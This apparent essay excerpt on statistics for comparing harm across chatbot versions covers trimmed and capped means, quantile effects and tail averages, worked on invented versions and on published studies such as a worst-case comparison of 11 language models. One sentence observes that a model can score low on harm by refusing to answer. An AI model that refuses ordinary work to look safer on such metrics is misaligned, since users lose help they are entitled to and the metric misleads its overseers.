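| Tail index α | Worst 0.1% | Worst 1% | Worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 22% | 37% |
| 2 | 3% | 10% | 22% |
| 3 | 1% | 5% | 14% |

The formula is roughly consistent with the eBay data. The top 1% of buyers accounted for 28% of spending, which the formula gives when the tail index α is about 1.4. Wang and Burke's own estimates of the index were between 1 and 2.

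For harm data, the table understates the share of harm that trimming removes, because most conversations score zero and only the harmful ones can follow a power law. If the harm rate is p, the worst share q of all conversations is the worst share q/p of the harmful ones, and the formula becomes (q/p)^(1−1/α). With a harm rate of 2%, trimming 0.1% of conversations removes the worst 5% of the harmful ones, so the table's last column applies. Trimming 1% removes the worst half of the harmful ones, which accounts for 79% of all harm at α = 1.5 and 89% at α = 1.2. Even at α = 3, where the variance is finite, it accounts for 63%.

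The same share determines how much of a change capping hides. *On the Benefit of Blocking for Online Experiments with Skewed Data* shows that if a treatment raises every outcome by the same small percentage, a fixed cap hides a fraction of the average effect equal to the share of the total from outcomes above the cap. At α = 1.5 with no zeros, a cap at the 99th percentile would hide 22% of such an effect.

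That is a fairly mild case, since the treatment affects everyone in proportion. The paper also simulated an effect confined to the top tenth of a population in which the top 1% held 40% of the total. Capping reduced the standard deviation of the estimates from 0.186 to 0.031, but it removed 56% of the effect, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 68% of the time. A more aggressive method, which weighted groups of users by the inverse of their variance, gave what the paper calls "tight precision about the wrong quantity", with a standard deviation of 0.001 and 99.9% of the effect missed.

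Capping within groups of similar users did much better. When users were split into 20 groups by their size before the experiment, each with its own cap, capping removed only 16% of the effect, and coverage returned to 95%. The remaining distortion is mostly in the top group, where an analyst can look for it. A developer could try this if something known in advance, such as a user's earlier flagged conversations, predicted severe harm. But if severe failures are spread unpredictably over users, every group has its own small tail, and the caps cut off all of these tails.

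Chao and colleagues' reanalysis of complaints against investment advisers shows how much an estimate can depend on the top 2% of real data. Capping the data at the 99th percentile cut the estimated rise from 0.137 complaints per 100 advisers to 0.055. The original study reported 0.028, and Chao and colleagues found that its code had capped the data at the 98th percentile, although its text described a 1% cut-off. The high values may reflect serious misconduct at a few firms or accidents of firm size, since one complaint at a firm with two advisers counts as 50 per 100. With a standard error of 0.10, the uncapped estimate is too imprecise to settle the matter.

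### Medical costs

Athey and colleagues provide the clearest test on real data of what happens when the constant-shift assumption fails. They used insurance records of 103,662 hospital admissions of men aged 45 to 64 with pneumonia. About 5,500 of the men had previously taken alpha blockers, a class of drugs that may reduce inflammation. Athey and colleagues treated the two groups as if they had been randomly assigned, drew 1,000 samples, each with 200 users and 3,565 non-users, and estimated the difference in average cost in each sample. They knew the true difference from the full records.

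| Estimator | Bias | Standard deviation | Root mean squared error | 95% intervals containing the true difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | −$108 | $4,567 | $4,566 | 93% |
| Difference in medians | $3,345 | $1,271 | $3,578 | 46% |
| Trimmed means | $3,877 | $641 | $3,929 | 0% |
| Capped means | $2,816 | $1,384 | $3,138 | 52% |

The trimmed means were seven times as precise as the ordinary ones, but none of their confidence intervals contained the true difference. An analyst with only one sample would have seen an interval about $3,000 wide instead of $17,000, with no sign that it missed the true difference.

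Athey and colleagues judge their results more favorably, writing that the estimators they propose "perform reasonably well in this setting", even though the two they mainly recommend had coverage of only 1% and 3% in the same dollar comparison. Their judgment makes more sense for the part of the simulation that targeted the average difference in log cost, where the intervals of every estimator, including the trimmed means, contained the target about 95% of the time. When they converted the log results back into dollars, assuming that the drugs changed every patient's cost by the same percentage, the trimmed means had 86% coverage. They also argue that a weighted average of quantile effects is meaningful even when it differs from the average effect. That's reasonable for someone who wants to know what happened to most patients, but an insurer needs the average effect because it pays the total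 cost.

Logarithms are less useful for measuring harm. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so analysts often use log(1 + x) instead. On that scale a minor harm scores 0.69 and a severe failure 6.9, so a severe failure again counts as about ten minor harms. The developer would find almost no difference between A and B, just as with a cap of 10.

The table also shows why a lower squared error is weak support for trimming. Both the trimmed and the capped means had a lower squared error than the ordinary difference in means because their bias was smaller than its noise. But a larger sample reduces noise without reducing the bias from trimming a fixed share. If the bias stayed the same, about 36% more patients would have been enough to give the ordinary difference in means a lower squared error than the trimmed one.

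Squared error may also be the wrong measure for deciding whether to release something. The capped estimates in the Amazon experiments had much lower squared error than the plain difference in means. *Towards Optimal Estimators for Randomized Control Trials* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studied 556 experiments, again from Amazon's supply chain, and measured regret as well as squared error. Regret is the loss from adopting a harmful change or rejecting a useful one, multiplied by the number of units affected. Weighted least squares, a regression that counts some observations more than others, had the lowest squared error, but the plain difference in means had the lowest regret. Tripuraneni and colleagues had already found that giving large values less weight clearly improved accuracy but did not lead to significantly more profitable decisions.

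The regret result is less certain than the squared-error result, because Parikh and colleagues can estimate differences in squared error without bias but can only bound the bias in their regret estimates. Still, regret is closer to what matters in a release decision, because a mistake about a large effect counts in full.

### Bounded influence

Statisticians designed these estimators to ignore extreme values, and they have two standard ways to describe how well an estimator does so. The influence function gives the effect on an estimate of adding a small amount of data at the value x. For the mean and for a trimmed mean that drops the top share β, it is

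mean: x − E[X]

trimmed mean: (min(x, q) − E[min(X, q)]) / (1 − β)

where q is the quantile at which the cut falls. The first expression grows without limit as x grows. The second stops growing at q, so statisticians say that the trimmed mean has bounded influence. Athey and colleagues give the general rule: the slope of the influence function at x equals the weight that the estimator gives to that quantile, so the function is flat wherever the weight is zero.

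Suppose one harmless conversation under version A had instead been a severe failure. The mean would rise by 0.001, about as much as the whole difference between A and C, while the 1% trimmed mean would rise by about a millionth. If the failure had been a thousand times worse, with a score of a million, the mean would rise by 1, but the trimmed mean would still rise by about a millionth.

The breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that someone would have to replace with arbitrary values to push the estimate beyond any limit. Replacing a single observation is enough for the mean, while a trimmed mean that drops the worst 1% requires replacing just over 1%. A high breakdown point is useful when measuring instruments occasionally malfunction, but for harm it means that 10,000 conversations in a million could become arbitrarily bad while the trimmed mean stayed bounded. A version with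 10,000 severe failures and no minor harms would have a 1% trimmed mean of zero, the best possible result, although it had a hundred times as many severe failures as A. Its capped mean, with a cap of 1, would be 0.01, half that of A.

Because trimming bounds the influence of extreme values, choosing the trimming share that minimizes variance, as Jaeckel's rule does, also tends to discard the tail. For version A, the standard error falls from 0.01 without trimming to 0.00014 once the analyst has trimmed all the severe failures, so removing them counts as an improvement under the rule.

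*Heavy Tail Robust Estimation and Inference for Average Treatment Effects* (Chaudhuri and Hill, 2024) works out the general case for power-law tails with infinite variance. Dropping more observations always reduces the variance but increases the bias. By the paper's formulas, doubling the number dropped at α = 1.5 lowers the standard error by about 11% and raises the bias by about 26%. An analyst who minimises only the variance will always want to drop more. If the analyst minimises the mean squared error, which includes the bias, the best choice is to drop very few, because the bias dominates except when α is exactly 2.

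In an A/B test, the biases cancel if the two versions have the same tail, as A and C do. To choose the trimming share by mean squared error, a developer would therefore have to know how much the tails differ, which is one of the things the test is meant to measure.

### Extreme scores that are mistakes

The best argument for trimming harm data is that it protects against a grader that labels harmless conversations, such as fiction, as severe failures. But trimming also removes the real severe failures. Oliveira and colleagues show that if up to a share ε of the scores may be wrong and the variance is finite, their error bound for the trimmed mean contains a term proportional to σ√ε, and no other estimator can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor. Under version A, with σ = 10 and one wrong score in 10,000, σ√ε is 0.1, which equals the severe failures' entire contribution to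 the mean.

The developer would do better to read the conversations than to rely on a formula. The comparison of A and B has only about 300 apparent severe failures among two million conversations. A few people could check them all in days, without knowing which version produced each conversation, and remove the false alarms. Unlike trimming, this keeps the real failures. Neither method can recover severe failures that the grader missed.

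### Dropping only a handful

Oliveira and colleagues recommend dropping only about five observations at each end, which avoids most of the problems with trimming a fixed share. In the comparison of A and B, this leaves about 95 severe failures under A and 195 under B, and the difference between the means barely changes.

It works because there are many more than five severe failures. In a test with 20,000 conversations per version, we would expect two severe failures under A and four under B. Dropping the five worst conversations would remove every severe failure from B in 79% of tests, and from A in nearly all of them. The developer would then be comparing only minor harms, and B has fewer of those.

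This is consistent with the theorem, which only limits the error to a certain number of standard errors. Suppose a sample of n conversations contains k severe failures, each with score s. They add ks/n to the mean, and the standard error is about s√k/n, so dropping them all moves the estimate by about √k standard errors. With only five severe failures, that is about 2.2 standard errors, which is well within the limit.

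The most worrying case is a new version that fails in a way the old one never did. For example, the new version might have five severe failures and the old one none. If both versions were equally prone to such failures and had equal numbers of conversations, the chance that all five would occur under the new one would be 1 in 32. Trimming the five most harmful conversations from each version would remove this evidence. Trimming is safer if a developer first counts the severe failures and drops observations only when that count is far larger than the number to be dropped.

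### Adding back an estimate of the tail

Chaudhuri and Hill instead trim, estimate how much the trimmed values contributed, and add that amount back. They developed the method for studies without random assignment, where analysts weight each person's outcome by the inverse of that person's chance of receiving the treatment they got. Someone who had a one-in-a-thousand chance counts a thousand times, so the weighted outcomes can have heavy tails even when the outcomes themselves don't.

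They drop the k most extreme values and estimate the tail index α and the scale d of the power law from a larger set of extreme values. For an upper tail, the correction is approximately

d^(1/α) · α/(α − 1) · (k/n)^(1−1/α)

This is the earlier integral for the worst share q, with q = k/n and d = m^α. The estimate of α depends on how many extreme values go into it, so that number is chosen to bring the corrected result as close as possible to the untrimmed mean. If the uncorrected trimmed mean is closer still, it is used instead.

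In simulations with 100 to 1,000 observations, trimming removed only one or two. The estimates had little bias and were close to normally distributed, even when the untrimmed estimates were far from normal. Trimming by personal characteristics instead of by the weighted outcomes required dropping up to 145 times as many observations to do about as well. The bias correction therefore seems to work for smooth power-law data, and is clearly better than trimming 1% and ignoring the bias.

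Severity scores are rarely that smooth. The method divides each of the largest values by a cut-off and estimates α from the logarithms of these ratios. Under version A, the 100 largest scores are all 1,000 and the next 19,900 are all 1. Using the 200 largest scores gives α = 0.29, which implies an infinite mean and makes the correction meaningless. Using the 1,400 largest gives α = 2.0. A finer severity scale would help, but only if graders could apply it consistently.

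Even with perfect scores, the correction assumes that moderately extreme cases show how bad the most extreme ones are. That may hold for costs or spending, where the same process produces large and very large values. It's less plausible for a chatbot, whose worst failures may have different causes from its ordinary ones. If a new version began to help a few users plan violence but otherwise behaved as before, the cases used to fit the tail might hardly change. The developer would then replace observed severe failures with an estimate based on milder ones.

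## Comparing quantiles instead of averages

A developer can also compare the two versions' severity scores at a quantile, such as the median or the 99th percentile, instead of averaging them. A quantile depends only on how the conversations rank, so nobody has to decide how many minor harms equal one severe failure. If severe failures scored 10,000 instead of 1,000, versions A and B would still differ at the same quantiles, but by a larger amount.

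The quantile treatment effects Δ(u), the differences between the two versions' quantiles, together contain the ordinary difference in means. Drawing u at random between 0 and 1 and reading off the quantile Q(u) amounts to drawing a conversation at random, so the mean is the integral of Q(u), and therefore

∫ Δ(u) du = mean of the new version − mean of the old, with u running from 0 to 1

For B minus A, Δ(u) is −1 when u is between 0.98 and 0.980895, where A has minor harms and B has harmless conversations. It is 999 when u is between 0.9998 and 0.9999, where B has severe failures and A has minor harms. It is zero everywhere else. The integral is −1 × 0.000895 + 999 × 0.0001 = 0.099005, which is the difference between the two mean severities. Choosing any summary of the quantiles, whether a single percentile or the overall average, therefore means choosing how to weight Δ(u).

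Δ(u) compares the overall distributions of harm under the two versions, not the effect on any particular user. As *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) explains, the difference between two medians is generally not the median of the individual differences, and an experiment can't reveal the median individual difference because nobody experiences both versions. B might harm the same 100 people as A and 100 more, or it might harm 200 entirely different people, and Δ(u) would be the same. For a developer who has to give everyone the same version, the two overall distributions are enough.

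### The most precise weights

Under the constant-shift assumption, the choice of weights affects only precision, and Athey and colleagues derive the most precise weights:

w(u) ∝ −(log f)″ at the score Q(u)

Here f is the density of the scores, or how closely they are packed around a given value, and the two primes mean the second derivative. A quantile gets more weight where the logarithm of f bends downward more sharply.

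- For normal data, the log density is a parabola and bends equally everywhere. All quantiles get the same weight, and the best estimator is the difference in means.
- For double exponential data, the log density consists of two straight lines that meet at the median. All the weight goes there, and the best estimator is the difference in medians.
- For Cauchy data, the weights are proportional to −cos(2πu) · sin²(πu). They peak at the median, reach zero at the 25th and 75th percentiles, and are negative beyond those.

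The weights are negative throughout any power-law tail, because the log density there is −(α + 1) log x plus a constant, and its second derivative, (α + 1)/x², is positive. If a new version made only its worst conversations worse, trimming would ignore the change, but this estimator, the most precise one here, would show a slight fall in harm. The negative weights are small (about −0.04 at a Cauchy value of 10, on a scale where the average weight is 1), and Athey and colleagues suggest setting a floor of zero if they cause concern.

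Since nobody knows the density in advance, the weighted-quantile estimator first estimates it and its derivatives from the old version's data. The estimator adapts very well when the constant-shift assumption holds, and on the house prices it was slightly more precise than trimming, with a standard deviation of $946. On the pneumonia costs, where the assumption failed, it did about as badly as trimming. The formula can't be applied to the severity scores of A and B, because scores of only 0, 1 and 1,000 have no density.

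### Why high quantiles are noisy

The density also determines how precisely a single quantile can be estimated. With n independent observations, the variance of the sample quantile is approximately

u(1 − u) / (n f²)

where f is the density at the quantile. The top of the fraction comes from the share of the sample that falls below the true quantile. Like any proportion, it varies by chance, with variance u(1 − u)/n. Dividing by f² turns this error in the share into an error in the score. Where scores are sparse, moving up by a tiny share of the sample can mean a large jump in severity.

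Towards the top of the distribution u(1 − u) gets smaller, which on its own would make the estimate more precise, but in a heavy tail f² shrinks faster. For a power law with tail index α, the density at the quantile is α(1 − u)/Q(u), so the standard error as a fraction of the quantile is about

1/(α√k)

where k is the number of observations above the quantile. Suppose α is 1.5 and each version has a million conversations. At the 99th percentile, with 10,000 conversations above it, a test has 80% power to detect a rise of about 2.6%. At the 99.99th percentile only 100 conversations lie above, and the rise would have to be about 26%. That is noisy, but the mean has infinite variance at this α, so the usual power calculation isn't possible for it at all. (For quantiles with hardly any data beyond them, *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*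 (2021) and *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2026) extrapolate from the shape of the tail.)

### Quantiles at LinkedIn and Snap

Online companies use quantiles mostly to measure speed. *Large-Scale Online Experimentation with Quantile Metrics* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes a system built at LinkedIn for comparing the median and 90th percentile of page-loading times. Its example is two imaginary websites whose pages take half a second to load on average. One loads every page in half a second, while the other loads 90% of its pages instantly and the rest in five seconds. Users would find the second one slow, but the average doesn't show this.

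Page loads at LinkedIn were not independent, because a member with an old phone and a poor connection has many slow ones. When Liu and colleagues applied the formula above as though the loads were independent, it understated the standard deviation by a median of 74%. With an error that large, a test meant to raise false alarms in 5% of comparisons raises them in 61%.

The bootstrap gives valid results, but at LinkedIn's scale it took days. It repeatedly draws members at random, with replacement and with all their page loads, and recalculates the quantile each time. Liu and colleagues instead replaced u(1 − u) with a variance calculated from per-member counts, and estimated the density from the page loads close to the quantile. This was more than 500 times faster, and the system could process 300 billion rows in about two hours. They compared it with the bootstrap on 242 datasets from real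 experiments and counted any difference of more than 5% in the standard deviation as an error. There were seven errors, six of them at the 90th percentile, which fits their observation that the density is harder to estimate in the tail.

Even at the median, the p-value can depend heavily on how the density is estimated. *CONQ* (Wang and Zhang, 2020) gives an example from Snap, the company behind Snapchat, where a change reduced the median time to open one part of the app by 0.4%. The LinkedIn method has a setting for how wide a range of nearby data to use when estimating the density. The recommended setting gave a p-value of 0.044, while other settings gave p-values from 10⁻³⁴ to 0.35.

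Their own method avoids the density. It calculates a margin of error for the share of events below a given value, moves up and down from u by that margin, and takes the values at those two points. Snap uses it to compare every percentile from the 20th to the 99th. In one experiment, a performance measure got worse from about the 20th to the 80th percentile and improved above the 90th, because the change slowed fast phones and sped up slow ones. When measuring harm, a developer would want to know about the reverse pattern, where a new version is slightly better for most people and worse for those already doing badly.

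Wang and Zhang also tested the method on 54 comparisons between identically treated groups, using 15 measures, which gave 810 results at each percentile. With a lenient correction for multiple testing, they found no false alarms up to the 75th percentile, five at the 90th and eight at the 95th. Eight in 810 is still very few, but the increase occurs at the high percentiles, where the variance formula would lead us to expect problems.

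Developers who check the data repeatedly during a release increase the chance of a false alarm with each check. *CAQ* (Lu and Oh, 2026) combines a correction for repeated checks with one for several events per user. In simulations at the 90th percentile, with up to 1,000 users and a target false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the combined test raised false alarms in 1.2% of runs. The rate was 35.6% for a test that corrected only for several events per user and 34.2% for one that corrected only for repeated checks. The corrections reduce the test's power, and it detected a small difference in 29% of runs and one twice as large in 90%. The test also assumes a smooth distribution with a positive density around the quantile, which is true of loading times but not of most severity scores.

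### Versions A and B at the usual percentiles

Even with valid standard errors, the percentiles that companies normally report would not separate the three invented versions:

| Percentile | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 95th | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99th | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 99.9th | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 99.985th | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |

B has twice as many severe failures as A, but every percentile down to the fourth row is the same for both. More data would not help, because these are the true values. A and B differ only in two bands, which together cover less than a thousandth of all quantiles.

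The 99.985th percentile does reliably separate A from B. It equals 1,000 whenever a sample of a million contains more than 150 severe failures. Samples from A contain about 100 and samples from B about 200, so chance rarely puts either on the wrong side of 150. But choosing this percentile requires knowing roughly how common severe failures are under both versions. The 99.99th percentile would be a poor choice, because it falls right at the edge of A's severe failures and would equal 1,000 in nearly half of all samples from A. A developer who knows enough to pick the right percentile might as well count the severe failures.

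LinkedIn's example of two imaginary websites has the same weakness. If 9% of the second site's pages took five seconds instead of 10%, its 90th percentile would be zero and it would look like the faster site.

Comparing whole quantile curves may not show which model is better either. One model is clearly better than another if it does at least as well at every quantile. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, scored the answers of several language models by combining eight automatic measures. The quantile curves gave no clear ordering, and the researchers turned to averages over the worst outcomes. A and B can't be ordered by their quantile curves because B is better in one band and worse in the other, but A ranks above C because C is not better at any quantile.

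### Ties and zeros

These blank results occur partly because so many conversations share the same score. With yes/no labels, every quantile is either 0 or 1, and the only information is where the values switch, which gives the harm rate. OpenAI, for instance, used labels like this when it had a model grade new answers to about 100,000 public conversations for 19 categories of misalignment and safety problems, and compared how often each occurred. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) likewise estimates how often a model will misbehave after release.

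Excess zeros also make the usual measures of uncertainty misleading. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* analyses earnings from a job-training experiment in which 30% of participants earned nothing. At the 10th percentile, the estimated effect and its standard error were both 0.00 only because both groups had zeros there, so the tiny standard error is not precise evidence of no effect. At the 25th percentile, the estimate was 1.4 standard errors from zero, which is not significant, but an exact test that reshuffles who received the training gave a p-value of 0.003. The results differ because quantile estimates near a large block of zeros are far from normally distributed.

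Chernozhukov, Fernandez-Val and colleagues (2016), in *Generic Inference on Quantile and Quantile Effect Functions for Discrete Outcomes*, show how to get valid results when scores are tied. Using the unaltered data, they start with the share of observations at or below each score. They put a confidence band around all these shares at once, turn it into a band for the quantiles, and subtract one group's band from the other's. Some analysts instead break the ties by adding a little random noise, which changes the quantity being estimated.

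They applied this to 23,441 people in a lottery for public health insurance in Oregon, almost 40% of whom had not seen a doctor in the previous six months. Winning the lottery reduced the share with no visits from 43% to 37%. The band also showed more visits at higher quantiles and no clear fall at any quantile. It is harder to say whether insurance led people who would have gone anyway to go more often, because it also brought in new patients. The researchers could read that effect directly from the quantiles only by assuming that the new patients went just once. The same ambiguity arises when a new model version harms more people and the harms also look more severe.

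On the invented data, a 95% band of this kind would detect both differences between A and B: a fall of 1 just above the 98th percentile and a rise of 999 between roughly the 99.984th and 99.987th percentiles. This is because the band is built from the share of conversations above each score, where the doubling from 0.01% to 0.02% is clear (z = 5.8). The method can therefore handle ties, provided that the analyst examines every quantile instead of a few familiar ones.

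### Cases above the quantile

A finer severity scale would remove most of the ties, but quantiles still wouldn't reflect how bad the cases above them are. Adding a conversation that scores above the 99th percentile raises the estimate of that percentile by the same small amount whether the score is just above it or a million times higher. A conversation's influence on a trimmed mean grows with its score up to the cut-off, while its influence on a quantile depends only on whether it scores above or below that quantile.

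Suppose two versions have the same 99th percentile and power-law tails above it, with a tail index α of 2 for the old version and 1.5 for the new one. The average score in the worst 1% is α/(α − 1) times the 99th percentile, so it rises from twice that percentile to three times. Comparing the 99th percentiles would miss this 50% increase. Comparing a higher percentile would reveal it, but the estimate would be less precise, and the comparison would still miss changes above that percentile.

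Economists' experience with quantiles can tell us only a limited amount about harm. Meager (2022), in *Aggregating distributional treatment effects*, combined studies of microcredit and found a precise zero effect on outcomes such as household profit from the 5th to the 75th percentile, with large but uncertain effects in the upper tail. Meager considers the quantile estimates more reliable than averages because the data are fat-tailed, and they are better evidence about what microcredit does for most households. But the total effect depends heavily on the upper tail, where the quantiles are uncertain too, and a developer worried about severe failures needs to know about the same part of the distribution.

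### Where quantiles work

Quantiles work well for harm that varies continuously, such as the money people lose through an AI agent's mistakes. Suppose 2% of tasks cause a loss and the losses follow a power law with α = 1.5. The 99th percentile is easy to interpret because it is the median loss among the tasks that cause one. If a new version causes 5% more losses of every size, the 99th percentile rises by a factor of 1.05^(1/α), or about 3.3%. With a million independent tasks per version, z is about 3.5. Comparing the share of tasks with a loss would give a z of 5.0, so the quantile is less sensitive to this change. But the quantile would also respond if losses became larger without becoming more common. The mean would be of little use for detecting either change because its variance is infinite.

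Adding up harm per user can help as well. It gives one number for each user, so correlated conversations no longer distort the standard error, and fewer of the numbers are zero. The effect on severe failures is less predictable. If every user has the same number of conversations and harms strike independently, the 99th percentile of total severity per user is:

| Conversations per user | Version A | Version B |
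|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 3 |
| 60 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 150 | 1,002 | 1,003 |

If each user has 30 conversations, fewer than 1% of users experience a severe failure under either version, so the 99th percentile doesn't reflect the difference between them. With 60 conversations, the share is 0.6% under A and 1.2% under B, so only B's severe failures reach the 99th percentile. With 150, the share is above 1% under both versions, and their 99th percentiles are nearly equal again.

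Real users differ widely in how much they talk to a chatbot, and harm is probably concentrated among some of them, so the totals would be more spread out and the jumps less abrupt. Still, the same doubling of severe failures could be obvious in a two-month test and invisible in a one-month or five-month test. A developer using per-user quantiles should fix the length of the test in advance and compare a range of high percentiles instead of just one.

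## Averages over the worst cases, and models fitted to the tail

Trimming and capping gain precision by giving up information about severe failures. A developer who wants those failures to count in full needs to assume something about the tail, however much data they have. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that without such an assumption, no valid test of a mean has useful power.

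A test is valid here if its false-alarm rate stays at or below a chosen level, such as 5%, for every distribution the analyst considers possible. The theorem applies whenever these distributions all have finite means, together cover every possible mean, and include all mixtures of one another. Assuming a finite variance doesn't help, because the theorem holds even if all moments exist, as Müller (2020) notes in *A More Robust t-Test*.

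The proof is short. Suppose an analyst tests whether the mean equals m. Take any distribution P with a different mean, and mix in a tiny share ε of enormous values, chosen so that the mixture's mean is exactly m. With probability (1 − ε)^n, a sample of n conversations from the mixture contains none of the enormous values and looks exactly like a sample from P. Since m is the true mean of the mixture, a valid test rejects it there at most 5% of the time. Therefore

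(1 − ε)^n × (power against P) ≤ 5%

and because ε can be as small as we like, the power against P is at most 5% too. Ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time would work equally well.

The ordinary t-test has power, but it isn't valid. Suppose each conversation brings a benefit of 1, except that one in 10 million does damage of 9,999,999, so the average effect is exactly zero. In about 90% of samples of a million conversations, every value is 1, so the estimated standard error is zero and an analyst would conclude with complete confidence that the average effect is positive.

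Severity scores can't be negative, so mixing in enormous values can raise their mean but not lower it. A developer can therefore set a lower limit on a version's mean harm, for instance by using a lower confidence limit for the capped mean, which never exceeds the full mean. But as *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) explains, the developer can't set an upper limit without further restrictions. Without them, the developer can't conclude that the new version is safer than the old one, or the reverse, because either conclusion requires an upper limit on the safer version's mean harm.

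Oliveira and colleagues' guarantees for trimmed means are consistent with this. Their error bounds are multiples of the true standard deviation σ, and without a tail assumption no sample gives an upper limit on σ either.

A severity scale with a fixed maximum avoids the problem. If no conversation can score above 1,000, a kind of failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations adds at most 0.0001 to the mean. The empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses only this maximum and the sample variance, gives a margin of error of about 0.041 for version A's mean severity with a million conversations. The usual normal approximation gives 0.020, so making no other assumption about the tail roughly doubles the margin. But a failure far worse than anyone imagined when setting the scale still scores only 1,000. Harm measured in money or injuries has no natural maximum, so the developer has to assume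 something about the shape of the tail.

### The tail average

The tail average, or CVaR, keeps exactly what trimming discards. If β is the share of worst conversations that it covers and q the quantile where that share begins,

CVaR = q + E[max(X − q, 0)] / β

mean = (1 − β) × trimmed mean + β × CVaR

Under version A, the worst 1% of a million conversations consists of 100 severe failures and 9,900 minor harms, for an average harm of 10.99. Under version B, it consists of 200 severe failures and 9,800 minor harms, for an average harm of 20.98.

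Many papers instead define CVaR as the average of all scores at or above the quantile. The two definitions agree for smooth distributions but not when scores are tied. Version A's 99th percentile is 1, and 20,000 conversations score at least 1, so under this definition the "worst 1%" would be the worst 2%, with an average of 6.0.

The choice of β matters even more:

| Worst share | Version A | Version B | Version C |
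|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.40 | 4.38 | 2.42 |
| 1% | 10.99 | 20.98 | 10.99 |
| 0.02% | 500.5 | 1,000 | 500.5 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The first row is the mean multiplied by 20, because only about 2% of conversations are harmful and the worst 5% includes them all. The same is true for any harm with a rate below 5%, so the average of the worst 5% adds no information beyond the mean. At 0.01%, the tail average doesn't show B's doubling of severe failures, because the worst 100 conversations score 1,000 under every version. At 1%, it distinguishes A from B but not A from C.

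The tail average is also about as noisy as the mean. Its variance in large samples is approximately

Var[max(X − q, 0)] / (nβ²)

Comparing version B with version A on the average over the worst 1% of cases gives a z of 5.8, compared with 5.7 for the ordinary means. The two are close because the average over the worst cases still includes the severe failures, which caused nearly all the noise in the mean.

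With a power-law tail, the standard error of the tail average, as a fraction of its value, is about

(1/(α√k)) · √(2(α − 1)/(α − 2))

where k is the number of conversations in the worst share. The first factor is the relative error of the quantile where the tail begins. The second factor is 2 when the tail index α is 3, and 4.7 when α is 2.1. At α = 2 or below, the variance is infinite, as it is for the mean.

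### Eleven models compared by their worst answers

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, used the tail average to compare 11 language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three models acted as judges and rated each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. (Two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the 11 models under comparison.) The researchers combined the ratings into four numbers h₁ to h₄, each between 0 and 1, and from these calculated a score:

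L = −log(1 − h₁) − log(1 − h₂) − log(1 − h₃) − log(1 − h₄)

They added a tiny constant inside each logarithm to keep the score finite. Their main measure is the average of L over the worst 5% of prompts, about 45 per model.

| Model | Mean of L | Average of worst 5% | 95% interval for worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 1.31 to 2.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 3.30 to 4.25 |
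| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 3.15 to 3.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 3.87 | 3.48 to 4.27 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.59 | 3.90 | 3.34 to 4.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 | 4.07 to 4.94 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 | 5.29 | 4.95 to 5.61 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 | 5.11 to 6.49 |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 | 5.99 | 5.28 to 6.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.97 | 7.93 | 6.65 to 9.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 6.89 to 10.17 |

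Abhishek and colleagues' results give little support to their conclusions that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in their tails and that averages largely hide the worst behaviour. The models rank in the same order by mean and by tail average, except for two neighbours, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are close on both measures. Whenever two models' tail averages differ more than twofold, their means differ at least 2.8-fold. From the best model to the worst, the mean rises almost 14-fold and the tail average only fivefold.

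They also present gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat as a case where looking at the tail changes the decision. But gpt-oss-120b ranks seventh and DeepSeek Chat eighth on both measures, and the 95% interval for the difference between their tail averages runs from −0.23 to 1.25.

In these results, the worst 5% of prompts account for about half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total score but only a fifth of Llama 3.1 405B's. If this holds more generally, the tail will matter more as models improve, because a few bad answers will account for a growing share of the remaining harm.

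Every model answered the same prompts, so the researchers could resample prompts and recalculate all the models' results together, which removes some of the noise from unusually difficult prompts. An A/B test can't do this, because the two versions have different conversations. Even so, 11 of the 55 pairs of models were statistically indistinguishable by tail average. These were mostly close neighbours, which is usually what a developer is comparing when replacing one version with a slightly different one. The uncertainty intervals also leave out the randomness in how a model answers, since each model answered each prompt only once.

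The logarithm creates part of the tail, because raising one of the four numbers from 0.98 to 0.99 adds as much to L as raising it from 0 to 0.5. Abhishek and colleagues say that L is meaningful as an ordering but isn't a calibrated measure of harm, and an average also depends on the distances between scores. Still, the ranking hardly changed when they combined the ratings in other ways and averaged the worst 5% of the resulting scores, with rank correlations of at least 0.95. This makes the ranking more credible than the sizes of the gaps. A model can also get a low score by refusing to answer.

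Averages can still hide a tail, as they do for versions A and B, which have almost the same harm rate but very different tails. On these prompts and with this score, however, someone choosing a model by its mean would have made nearly the same choice as someone choosing by its tail.

### Fitting a curve to the tail

The tail average uses only the severities that happened to occur in the sample. The alternative is to fit a curve to the largest scores and let it stand in for the rest of the tail. The standard choice is the generalised Pareto distribution. Above a high threshold t,

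P(X > t + y | X > t) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

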